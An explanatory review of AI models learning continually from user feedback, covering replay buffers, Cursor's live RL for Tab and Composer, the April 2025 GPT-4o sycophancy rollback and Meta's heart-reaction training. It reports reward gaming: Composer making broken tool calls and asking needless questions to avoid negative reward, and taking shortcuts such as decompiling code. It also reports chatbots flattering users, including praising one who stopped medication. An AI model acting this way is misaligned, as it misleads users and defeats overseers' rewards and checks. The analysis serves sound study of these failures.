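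The right age limit therefore depends on how far each update moves the model. A limit of 25 may be safe at one learning rate and far too high at another, so developers would do better to monitor the effective sample size than to copy the number. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) is stricter, discarding data after ten training steps and always adding fresh replies to the replayed ones. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gradually lowers an example's priority as it ages.

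Reusing old data is worth the risk mainly when new data are hard to get. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested three algorithms on tasks where the model could generate as many new attempts as needed. Accuracy fell for all three as the number of updates per batch of attempts rose from 4 to 16. In CLaaS, which could not repeat a scenario, the extra training helped more than the slightly stale data hurt.

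It is less clear why self-distillation tolerates older data. Fallah and colleagues suggest that the slowly changing teacher is a better reference than the fixed probabilities stored with each reply, but they did not test this separately. The correction also shrinks as the student's predictions approach the teacher's. With an age limit of 25 for both methods, self-distillation was still 24.5 points ahead of REINFORCE++, so tolerance for old data is not the main source of its lead.

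### Learning from replies without replay

CLaaS would need another source of rewards to learn from ordinary conversations. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive rewards from whatever follows the agent's action, such as the user's next message or a program's output. They tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer.

A judge model reads the agent's response and the user's reply, then scores the response. It gives +1 if the user thanks the agent or moves to the next step, −1 if the user corrects the agent or repeats the request, and 0 if the reply is ambiguous. If the user explains what should have been different, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, if the user replies "you should have checked the file first", the judge scores the response −1 and writes a hint to check the file before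 answering. A self-distillation teacher then receives the hint and rescores the original response.

A vague or mistaken hint can make the teacher's predictions differ greatly from the student's. The judge writes up to three hints, and the system picks the one for which the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. It also limits the difference in log-probability for any token to 1, so a token that the teacher rates 100 times less likely than the student does is treated as only about 2.7 times less likely. This conservative update acts on the feedback itself and limits how much a single hint can change the student, but the effects of many similar hints can still add up.

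OpenClaw-RL trains after every 16 samples and then empties its buffer, so it doesn't replay old samples. This avoids stale data but gives up the repeated use of samples that helped in CLaaS.

Qwen3-32B simulated the users in the personal-assistant experiment: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all working with school maths problems. The student disliked answers that looked machine-written, with bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done". Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the user three times in a row.

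When all three users shared one model, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with scores and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that store notes and leave the weights unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. When each user had a separate model, updating the weights had almost no advantage, taking 15.0 sessions compared with 15.1 for both note-based systems.

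These numbers measure how fast the agent learns to please, but the tests were superficial. A long grading comment passed even if the grading was wrong. In one published example, the simulated teacher had asked for warmth. The untrained agent's comment to a pupil was "Correct answer: 189 hours." The trained agent praised almost every step of the same solution, calling one a "great catch" and another "brilliant work". This counted as a success, although the test could not distinguish warmth from flattery. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the personal agent kept its earlier abilities, but they warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns directly from its users.

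Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) did test other abilities in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They took about 14,000 logged conversations between real people and chatbots and gave the teacher each user's next message directly, without a judge or a separate hint. After training, Qwen3-8B did better on every test, including general knowledge, where its score rose from 62.5 to 63.3. The 4-billion-weight model improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on a test of conversation but slipped from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These results are encouraging about forgetting. However, the logged replies came from older OpenAI models, and the trained models never served those users, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model's own behaviour shapes the next round of feedback. To study adaptation to individual users over time, Kleine Buening and colleagues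 also relied on simulations.

### Replaying the behaviour that changed most

Robot demonstrations are long sequences of images and movements, so keeping them all takes a lot of storage. *RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores only the beginnings of old demonstrations and has the robot's model generate the rest, which it can do because it predicts future camera images as well as actions. The robot learns from demonstrations of each task, not from ratings.

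For each old task, RIFAR keeps the first 16 time steps of each of 20 demonstrations. When a new task arrives, the model continues these openings into full sequences. Some look convincing but contain movements that would not produce the predicted images. A second network infers the movements between pairs of images and rejects sequences whose generated movements don't match. In a simulator, 44.0% of the unfiltered sequences succeeded when the robot carried them out, compared with 76.9% of those that passed the filter.

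Training on the new task then has two phases. For the first 500 steps, the model learns from the new demonstrations and the ten most reliable sequences for each old task. RIFAR then runs the models from before and after this phase on the same inputs from the old tasks and compares their predicted actions. It ranks the reliable sequences by the average change over the 20% of each sequence's inputs where the actions changed most. The ten sequences with the largest changes for each old task become the replay set for the last 300 steps.

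Lin and colleagues tested RIFAR on three sets of ten simulated tasks. In each set, the model learned six tasks together and the other four one at a time. The table shows results for the set in which the goals vary. Average success covers each stage's tasks from when the model learned them to the end. The last column shows the average percentage of its initial success on those tasks that the model later lost.

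| Method | Stored time steps per old task | Average success (%) | Success lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0 | 40.0 | 99.3 |
| EWC | 0 | 43.8 | 97.5 |
| REGEN (earlier generated replay) | 0 | 67.8 | 46.7 |
| RIFAR | 320 | 91.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 full demonstrations | about 1,300 | 90.7 | 4.9 |
| 50 full demonstrations | about 6,500 | 91.8 | 4.6 |

EWC's weight penalty barely helped. RIFAR matched the average success of storing ten demonstrations with a quarter of the data. It forgot more, but made up for this by learning new tasks slightly better. On a real robot arm that learned three tasks, average success was 57.8% with RIFAR, 50.4% with REGEN and 59.8% with 50 stored demonstrations.

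Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad sequences. On the same simulated set, replay sequences generated from stored openings reached 69.5%. Rejecting the bad ones raised this to 87.1%, and choosing sequences by how much the action had changed added another 3.8 points. In a separate test after one new task, replaying the most changed sequences gave 94.0% success, compared with 90.9% for random sequences and 87.4% for the least changed.

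Lin and colleagues caution that action drift is not the same as forgetting. A robot's actions can change a lot with no loss of skill, as when it approaches a bowl from the other side and still picks it up. A small change can also ruin the task, for example if the gripper closes a centimetre too early and misses. In their comparison, reselecting the replay set lowered average drift in every case, by 1% to 29%, but the largest single change sometimes grew. Drift is useful for choosing what to test or replay, but success has to be measured separately.

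A chatbot developer could compare the old and new versions by giving both the same stored requests. Automatically replaying the old replies that changed most would be riskier, because it would pull the chatbot back toward its old behavior most strongly where users had just taught it something new.

Generated replay also gets worse as the model forgets. For one old task in the table's set, 30 of 33 completed sequences passed the screening after the first new task, but only 2 of 20 passed after the fourth, so RIFAR filled the ten places with copies of those two. The screening network also trains partly on generated sequences, so its errors could accumulate. These problems could matter more in a deployed robot, which might learn hundreds of new tasks rather than four.

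### Different ages for reuse and retention

RIFAR uses replay to preserve old skills, while CLaaS uses it to learn more from scarce new data. CLaaS's buffer could hardly have preserved anything for long. After each block, training continued until fewer than 32 examples remained in the buffer, so almost no old examples were left to mix with the next block. At 5 to 10 seconds per update, an age limit of 50 updates equals four to eight minutes of continuous training.

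If an agent makes 200 updates a day, a replay buffer that discards examples more than 50 updates old keeps only the last six hours of data. If a few users write to the agent in Portuguese once a week, Portuguese will be absent from training for most of the week. Replaying their examples all week would mean keeping them for up to 1,400 updates, and importance weights would probably be useless at that age.

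The developer could keep two buffers. One would hold recent interactions, with a short age limit, for the reward-based training. The other would hold a small, varied sample of old requests with approved answers. The model would learn to imitate these answers, as in RIFAR, or to stay close to stored targets, as in COPR. Neither kind of training needs an importance weight, so old examples could stay in the buffer as long as their answers remained correct. The experiments with CLaaS and RIFAR each cover only one half of this design.

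Reuse also amplifies errors in human feedback. In CLaaS, a program gave the rewards, so an example used 27 times usually had a correct reward. If a user presses thumbs-up by mistake, or because a reply was flattering, a model using the same buffer trains on that rating 27 times. The age limit soon removes the rating from the buffer, but its effect on the weights remains.

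## Cursor's coding assistants, updated several times a day

CLaaS could train quickly because a program checked every reply. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates its assistants almost as quickly, but it has to infer rewards from how programmers behave at work. Its training loop is the best-documented commercial one, though the company reported the results of this live training itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and that the editor became Grok Build in November.

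### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs on every user action, more than 400 million times a day. The next edit is often impossible to predict, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to decide when to show nothing.

A separate filter could make that decision. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe one in GitHub Copilot that computed a score from 11 features, probably as an estimate of the chance of acceptance, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. In 2025 Cursor instead trained Tab itself with a policy gradient. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average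 reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward shows suggestions above that threshold and hides the rest. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

The basic policy gradient needs on-policy data, so after each update Cursor had to serve the new version to users before it could update again. Deploying a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

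The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted almost as many suggestions as before, or slightly more (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, the old model got 300 acceptances and 700 rejections for every 1,000 suggestions. For the same requests, the new one would make 790 suggestions and get 303 acceptances and 487 rejections. Programmers would notice the difference, but it would come mostly from showing fewer bad suggestions and very little from predicting more edits correctly.

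Hiding a suggestion also gives the model no evidence about whether the user would have accepted it. Suppose a code library becomes popular, and users would now accept a certain suggestion 40% of the time. Showing it would then earn an average reward of 0.15. If a single weight sets the probability q of showing it, the policy gradient is q(1 − q) · 0.15, which is 0.0375 when q is 50% but about 0.0015 when q is 1%. At 1%, the model would still relearn to show the suggestion, but about 25 times more slowly because it so rarely shows it.

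### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and changes code across a whole project. By March 2026 Cursor was also training it on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding sessions reproduce the computer well but not the person directing the work. Even so, Federico Cassano of Cursor said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake.

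Each deployment round begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole process takes about five hours.

Cursor can discard old interactions because new ones arrive so quickly, whereas CLaaS had to reuse a few hundred exchanges. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh data give a noisy signal and require large batches. Off-policy data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, users of a long-winded version might reward shorter explanations. If Cursor kept training on those ratings after the explanations had become short enough, the model would continue to shorten them.

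Even with on-policy data, Composer could lose rarely used skills. Jackson and colleagues describe no replay of older sessions and no KL penalty in the live loop, so much of the protection against forgetting depends on the release tests.

Cursor does use a KL penalty in its simulated training, and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discusses how to estimate the divergence from sampled outputs. For an output y drawn from the current policy, let r = π_anchor(y) / π(y). Two common estimates are

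k₁ = −ln r and k₃ = (r − 1) − ln r

Both estimators are correct on average, and k₃ varies less when the policies are close. But suppose the anchor gives two replies 50% each, while the current policy gives them 99% and 1%. The true divergence is 0.64 nats. The common reply gives k₃ = 0.19 and the rare one 45. A batch of 32 samples has a 72% chance of missing the rare reply, and its k₃ estimate is then 0.19, less than a third of the true value. The k₁ estimate from the same batch is 0.68. Cursor uses k₁ because k₃ becomes unreliable when the policy has moved far from the anchor.

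Cursor tested the live training of Composer 1.5 by giving some users the updated version. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how long the test ran, or whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. The gains are modest but plausible, and a test on real users is better evidence than a rising reward.

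### Feedback the agent could avoid

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

A plain policy gradient can produce this behaviour without any intention, as AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) also points out, although Jackson and colleagues write that the model did it deliberately. For example, an agent might attempt a hard task or make a broken call with equal probability. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, with +1 for success and −1 for failure, an attempt earns −0.6 on average. Broken calls contribute nothing to the gradient, so the gradient for the weight that favours attempts is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.15. Attempts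 become less likely and broken calls more likely, even though no broken call earned a reward. On an easy task with an 80% success rate, the gradient would be +0.15, and the agent would keep making attempts.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −1, the gradient on the hard task becomes 0.25 × (−0.6 + 1) = +0.1, so training again makes attempts more likely.

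In a subtler failure, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

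They do not give the formula, but a simple one shows how this can happen. Suppose an unwanted edit gets a reward of −0.25 and a wanted edit gets 0. An edit with probability p of being wanted then has an expected reward of −0.25(1 − p), which is negative unless the edit is certain to be wanted. A question gets 0, so asking always scores at least as well as editing. In the Tab example, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, so making a suggestion scores better on average than staying silent once p passes 25%.

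In both failures, Composer's behavior affected which feedback Cursor received. When Composer made a broken tool call, Cursor's software deleted the example. When Composer asked a question instead of editing, the programmer had no edit to reject. Fresh data do not solve this, because an agent that avoids hard edits produces fewer examples of them in every round. Importance weights can only increase the influence of the few that remain.

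The same avoidance can improve a success metric. Suppose programmers make 800 easy requests and 200 risky ones, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones. They keep 820 of 1,000 edits, or 82%. If the agent instead answers half of the risky requests with a question, they keep 770 of 900, or 86%. The share of edits kept rises even though programmers get less work done. Cursor's +2.28% would therefore be more informative alongside the number of edits and completed tasks.

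### A desktop assistant that could learn to stay silent

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, anticipated a similar problem in Coco, an assistant from November 2026 that watches a user's screen and decides when to offer help. A decision to intervene counts as correct if the user engages with the offer and as a mistake if the user rejects it. An agent that learned only from these reactions could intervene less and less, and would then get less feedback to learn from.

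To prevent this, the model later reviews the moments when Coco stayed silent and looks for signs that the user needed help soon afterwards, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or asking an AI directly. If it finds one, it marks the silence as a mistake and writes the output Coco should have given. Coco learns from that output by changing either its prompt or a small set of added weights.

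This could penalise the agent for staying silent, which Composer's reward did not do. But the signs are only indirect evidence that a user wanted help, since someone who repeats an operation may be practising it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are potential opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences. The same model also makes the decisions and later reviews them, so even with hindsight it may overlook the same kinds of need twice.

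With a 9-billion-parameter model and an evolving prompt, Coco became more active in tests with four simulated users. The share of needs it recognised rose from 17% to 49%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 5% to 25%. Most of the gain came from two users who welcomed a lot of help. For the user who mainly wanted to learn and be helped only when stuck, the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed needs and unwanted offers, stayed at 0.39.

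Shao and colleagues also had ten people use Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. They calculated it as

F1 = 2H / (2H + U + M)

where H is the number of helpful offers, U the number of unwanted ones and M the number of missed needs. They counted a missed need only if the user asked Coco for help, and they note that this may undercount. With 10 helpful offers, 5 unwanted ones and 5 requests, the score is 0.67. If there were also 15 needs that the user never mentioned, it should be 0.44. A user who gives up asking would therefore raise the score. The study also had no group using an unchanged Coco, so some of the improvement could come from people learning how to work with it.

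### How small declines add up

Jackson and colleagues use release tests to guard against a different danger, that a new version of Composer will be worse than the previous one. They do not say which version they use as the baseline. If they compare each version only with the one before it, small declines can accumulate, as they do with a moving anchor.

Suppose Cursor compared each version only with the one before it, and every update lowered the success rate by 0.3 percentage points. If the tests missed declines of that size, the rate would fall by 14.4 points after 48 updates, or ten days at five hours per update.

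The developer could easily miss a drop of 0.3 points. On a suite of 1,000 tasks with a success rate of about 60%, each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 2.2 points. For a 0.3-point difference to equal two standard errors, the developer would need more than 200,000 tasks. Comparing the versions task by task, or running each task several times, would reduce that number, but it would still be too large to run conveniently every five hours. If the developer compared each version with a fixed baseline, the same 1,000 tasks would be enough to detect the decline after about 15 updates, or three days, when it reached 4.5 points.

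A fixed baseline has to be a stored model rather than an old score, because the tests change. Cursor builds CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions and keeps making it harder. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench-3 and 52.2 on version 3.1. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, presents a better model, which scored 63.2 on version 3.1 and 56.1 on version 3.2. Comparing Composer 2's 61.3 with Composer 2.5's 56.1 would wrongly suggest that Composer had got worse.

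The tests can also leak into the training data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* presents CursorBench as free of this problem because its tasks do not come from public code. Later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an old snapshot of the company's codebase had accidentally entered that model's training data and given it an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the data for future models and did not report Grok 4.5's CursorBench score. There is no sign that this leak affected Composer, but a similar one could cause a release test to miss a real decline.

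Cursor also has separate tests for whether a model edits code when it should only answer a question, and for how it handles ambiguous requests. It runs controlled comparisons on live traffic too, which it says catch regressions that offline tests miss, such as output that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to a programmer. Each of these checks could detect a decline over many updates if it included an old enough version.

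### Whether users expose errors in the reward

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation. In simulation, a model that exploits a faulty reward gets a higher score. In live training, users who are trying to finish their work will complain or undo the changes, so each attempt to cheat becomes a "bug report" about the reward.

This argument fits programming better than most work. A programmer can often run the code at once and see it fail, whereas the simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment thanked the agent for actions they could not check. The clarifying questions, however, are poor evidence for the argument. Each question may have looked reasonable to the person who received it, but monitoring the overall editing rate revealed the problem. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the broken calls.

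They also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true, but the two failures happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users may keep code because it looks right, or because fixing it would take more time than it would save.

Delayed harm is harder still for the loop to correct. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a programmer finds a security hole in the edit a month later, Cursor could have made about 144 more updates by then. The example would be far off-policy, and the reward would probably already have counted the edit as a success. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. That would help with errors visible at the end of a task, but not with errors that appear weeks later.

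Developers can also catch some reward errors without users. During Composer 2's simulated training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor's researchers noticed such habits by monitoring the model, and sometimes added rewards to discourage them. Composer 2.5 found more elaborate shortcuts. Given a task to rebuild a deleted feature, it recovered a missing function signature from a leftover cache file. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor detected these shortcuts using AI agents as monitoring tools.

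Cursor also concluded that an overall reward is a weak way to correct one specific mistake. A single call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, the company applied self-distillation, as in CLaaS, to single turns, adding a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. A developer still has to notice a recurring mistake before writing a hint to correct it.

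### The argument for never stopping

In August 2026, Cursor still said on Composer 2.5's product page that it released improved versions several times a day. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, present Tab as an example of how deployed reinforcement learning should work in general.

Their argument starts from a definition by Abel and co-workers, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. A program that plays draughts perfectly can stop, because no further learning would improve it. Most deployed agents, however, have too little capacity, data or computing time to reach the best possible policy. The world around them also changes, for four reasons:

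- The agent's own actions change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
- Outside conditions shift, for example with the seasons or new regulations.
- The people in charge change their goals.
- Situations arise that never occurred in training.

Behdin and colleagues conclude that freezing an agent makes it perform worse than it would with further learning, provided it still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work.

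Cursor's evidence from Tab is weaker. The 21% and 28% figures compare a new model with the previous one, so they show that training on user reactions helped, but not that continual updates beat monthly retraining on the same kind of data. To test that, Cursor would have to freeze one version, keep updating another, and later compare both with a model retrained on a schedule.

The argument also leaves open how often to update. Cursor's rounds are short largely because its training method needs fresh data after every step, and Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that this constraint comes from the method rather than the problem. Programming languages and libraries rarely change enough in five hours to require a new model.

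They discuss the objection that periodic retraining is already a form of adaptation. They accept this, but argue that people then decide when and how the agent learns, which limits it to what those people know. Cursor's experience suggests that human control can be useful. Its loop collects feedback and updates the model quickly, but people noticed the fall in editing and fixed the reward. An agent that decided for itself when and how to learn would have had no reason to stop asking questions, since the questions protected its reward.

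Another objection is that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release and know how it fails. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes, unless people intervene in time. This is a fair point about an agent left untouched for years, but a developer can keep a policy fixed for a few weeks and test its replacement properly.

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to settings where the reward "exists and can be trusted", and they count suggestion acceptance rates among the reliable signals. An acceptance rate can be accurate for the suggestions users saw, but it doesn't cover those the agent withheld. They regard the agent's influence on its own surroundings as a background issue in Tab, but that influence caused both published failures in Composer.

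Their practical advice is more cautious than the title suggests: monitor constantly, run deliberate tests with altered rewards, and keep fallback policies that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly. A fallback could also serve as a long-term baseline. If Cursor kept a month-old version and gave it to a small random share of users, it could measure the combined effect of more than a hundred updates, much as Suhr and Artzi did when they redeployed their first CerealBar agent. The comparison would have to include work left undone, because an agent that had learned to avoid difficult edits might otherwise score better.

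## Chatbots trained on user reactions, and the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

People who ask a chatbot about a business plan or a family quarrel usually can't check the answer as quickly as a programmer can test code, and they may rate it by how pleasant it is to read. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily.

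OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes periodic retraining of GPT-4o, with five major updates in roughly the year after its launch in May 2024. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one new version. The weights stayed fixed between updates, so a deployment round lasted more than two months on average, compared with about five hours at Cursor.

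OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) quotes an exchange posted by a Reddit user, who told the chatbot that he was going to stop taking his medication. The chatbot replied that it was proud of him. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

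### How approval could outweigh the main reward

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

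Changes that pass tests separately can fail in combination. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its replies before training, and the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below a plain one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training cuts flattery to 0.6%. Now suppose one change to the reward adds 0.2 points for flattery and another adds 0.15. Alone, the first would result in a rate of 3.9% and the second 2.4%. Together they turn the 0.3-point penalty into a 0.05-point bonus, and the rate rises to 15.5%.

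OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Establishing the cause would require training versions that differed only in the thumbs reward and measuring how much each one flattered users, and OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. The evidence about memory is even weaker, because OpenAI saw memory worsen the flattery in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, and report that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. This agrees with the company's account of the ratings, but the teams made the diagnosis after the fact.

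### Why the release checks did not stop it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. The results of offline tests on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked flattery. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the release process. A test for flattery was feasible; Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

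The safety tests could block a release, but they focused on malicious users trying to cause harm, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. A request for an opinion on a weak business idea fits neither category.

OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions. The new version did well on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But training had already rewarded replies that users approved of, so a test based on approval was likely to favour the same replies. Flattery could also explain the higher usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH.

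Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After a later model's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably affect the average rating even if flattery harmed all of them. Some of them might also give the flattering replies a thumbs-up.

Expert testers who talked to the model before release came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI says some of them felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable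 user data. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Users in the A/B test had liked the version that many people complained about a few days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Compliments may please someone rating a single reply but annoy the same person after a week. The complaints were also selective feedback, since they came from the most vocal users. They exposed the problem but could not show how many people minded.

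### What the rollback restored

The rollback removed only the latest update, returning ChatGPT to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. On 27 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

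Preserving those abilities therefore meant keeping some of the flattery. Comparing HH with GG alone would also have understated how far HH had moved, as a moving anchor does. If OpenAI had run a flattery test on every version since GPT-4o's launch, it could have seen when the problem began and chosen a better starting point for retraining.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The reporting covers the spring and summer of 2025, so a version in full use for only a few days cannot account for all the cases. A collection of cases also cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

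### Whether the promised changes worked

In its longer account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions
- let volunteers try some versions in an early "alpha" phase
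- test more closely whether models follow its published principles of behaviour
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

Its first statement had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the best evidence of change. The company had begun scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

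The random sample avoids the selection bias of user ratings, but the company's own figures are preliminary and give the size of the reduction without the original rate. If the same kind of automatic scorer supplied both the training reward and the test result, the model could have learned to avoid only what the scorer recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, similarly objects that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler form that users don't notice. It still describes the reduction as a large improvement in the short term.

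OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a later update, on 3 October, that addressed more serious conversations and was made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

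These results show that OpenAI built the missing test and trained against flattery, but not whether it would hold back a popular model that failed the test. The commercial pressure also remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

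GPT-5 introduced a router that keeps learning after release. It chooses whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as which replies users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. Including correctness could limit the influence of user approval. The router doesn't write replies, but it could still learn to send people to whichever model they find more agreeable.

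### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's account lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model that differed only in how much reward they received in training for "love" reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach these hearts to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week.

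A smaller Llama model learned from a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score for replies to a fixed set of prompts correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts from real users. But the model was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

Han and colleagues combined this reward with one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3), and added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. They then tested all three on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

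| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is statistically solid but small in absolute terms, at about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, with a range from under 1% to almost 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the replies became more cheerful but less helpful. By the usual preference formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would choose the baseline's reply over the most heart-seeking version's about 56% of the time.

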